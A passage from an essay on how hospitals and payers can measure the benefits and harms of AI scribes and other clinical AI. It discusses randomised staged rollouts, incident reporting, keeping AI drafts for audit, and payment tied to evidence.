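By the time Afshar and Baumann presented the results, Wisconsin had extended the scribe to 556 clinicians. If it had randomised the order in which they all started and recorded 12 weeks of visits before and after each start, at 50 visits a week per clinician, it would have had about 330,000 visits from each period. That is enough to detect one extra harm per 1,000 visits if the harm also occurs in about 1 in 1,000 visits without the scribe. Detecting one extra harm per 10,000 visits would probably require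 several health systems to pool their data, because clinicians do not use the scribe in every visit.

Many organisations stage their rollouts without randomising the order in which people start. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) retrospectively studied a 13-month rollout in a Stanford emergency department in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. They could adjust for recorded differences between physicians and patients, but not for unrecorded reasons why some physicians started earlier. Randomising the order would have cost little compared with the software.

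A staged rollout has two limits. The comparison ends when the last group starts, so it can miss harms that take years to appear. The vendor can also change the software at any time, so Wisconsin's team checks its records over rolling two-week periods for sudden changes in how clinicians use the tool and how long they spend on notes.

Incident reporting needs no comparison group and can cover every hospital. Suppose AI scribes seriously harm one patient in 10,000 visits and staff report 5% of cases. Across 2.5 million visits, that gives 250 harmed patients and about a dozen reports. A dozen reports of the same unusual error, such as a scribe recording a relative's medicine as the patient's, could be enough to prompt a fix, but a dozen missed diagnoses would go unnoticed among all the other missed diagnoses. Researchers also can't calculate the rate of harm from reports, because in practice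 nobody knows what share of cases staff report.

A report is useful only if the hospital can establish that AI was involved and what it produced. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on software that health workers build with AI, cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident they could produce a complete record of their AI's activity within 30 days. For ambient documentation, hospitals could start by keeping the AI's original draft alongside the signed note, which would be inexpensive.

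Tying payment to evidence suits image-reading software best, because insurers already pay for some of it. A public insurer could pay for a new tool for three years and continue only if a registry showed that patients did better. This approach could have settled the question of computer-aided mammography sooner. Insurers have much less influence over a free chatbot or a predictive model that comes with the EHR, so the hospital would have to set the conditions for those tools, for example by requiring the vendor to supply usage data for an independent study.

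The payer would also have to choose the outcome carefully. If it paid for any scribe that saved time in a randomised trial, Nabla would already qualify, although its UCLA trial did not establish whether patients were better off. Any small hospital that could not afford to collect the data would also lose the payment, even if the tool worked.

The American Heart Association's advisory *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Jain, Goto and colleagues, 2025) recommends matching the amount of testing to the risk. Software that schedules appointments would then need little more than a local check, while a tool that recommends treatments would need a study of patient outcomes. The advisory identifies the association's existing network of hospital registries as one way to do this testing. Registries that already record how patients fare could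 add a field for whether a clinician used AI.
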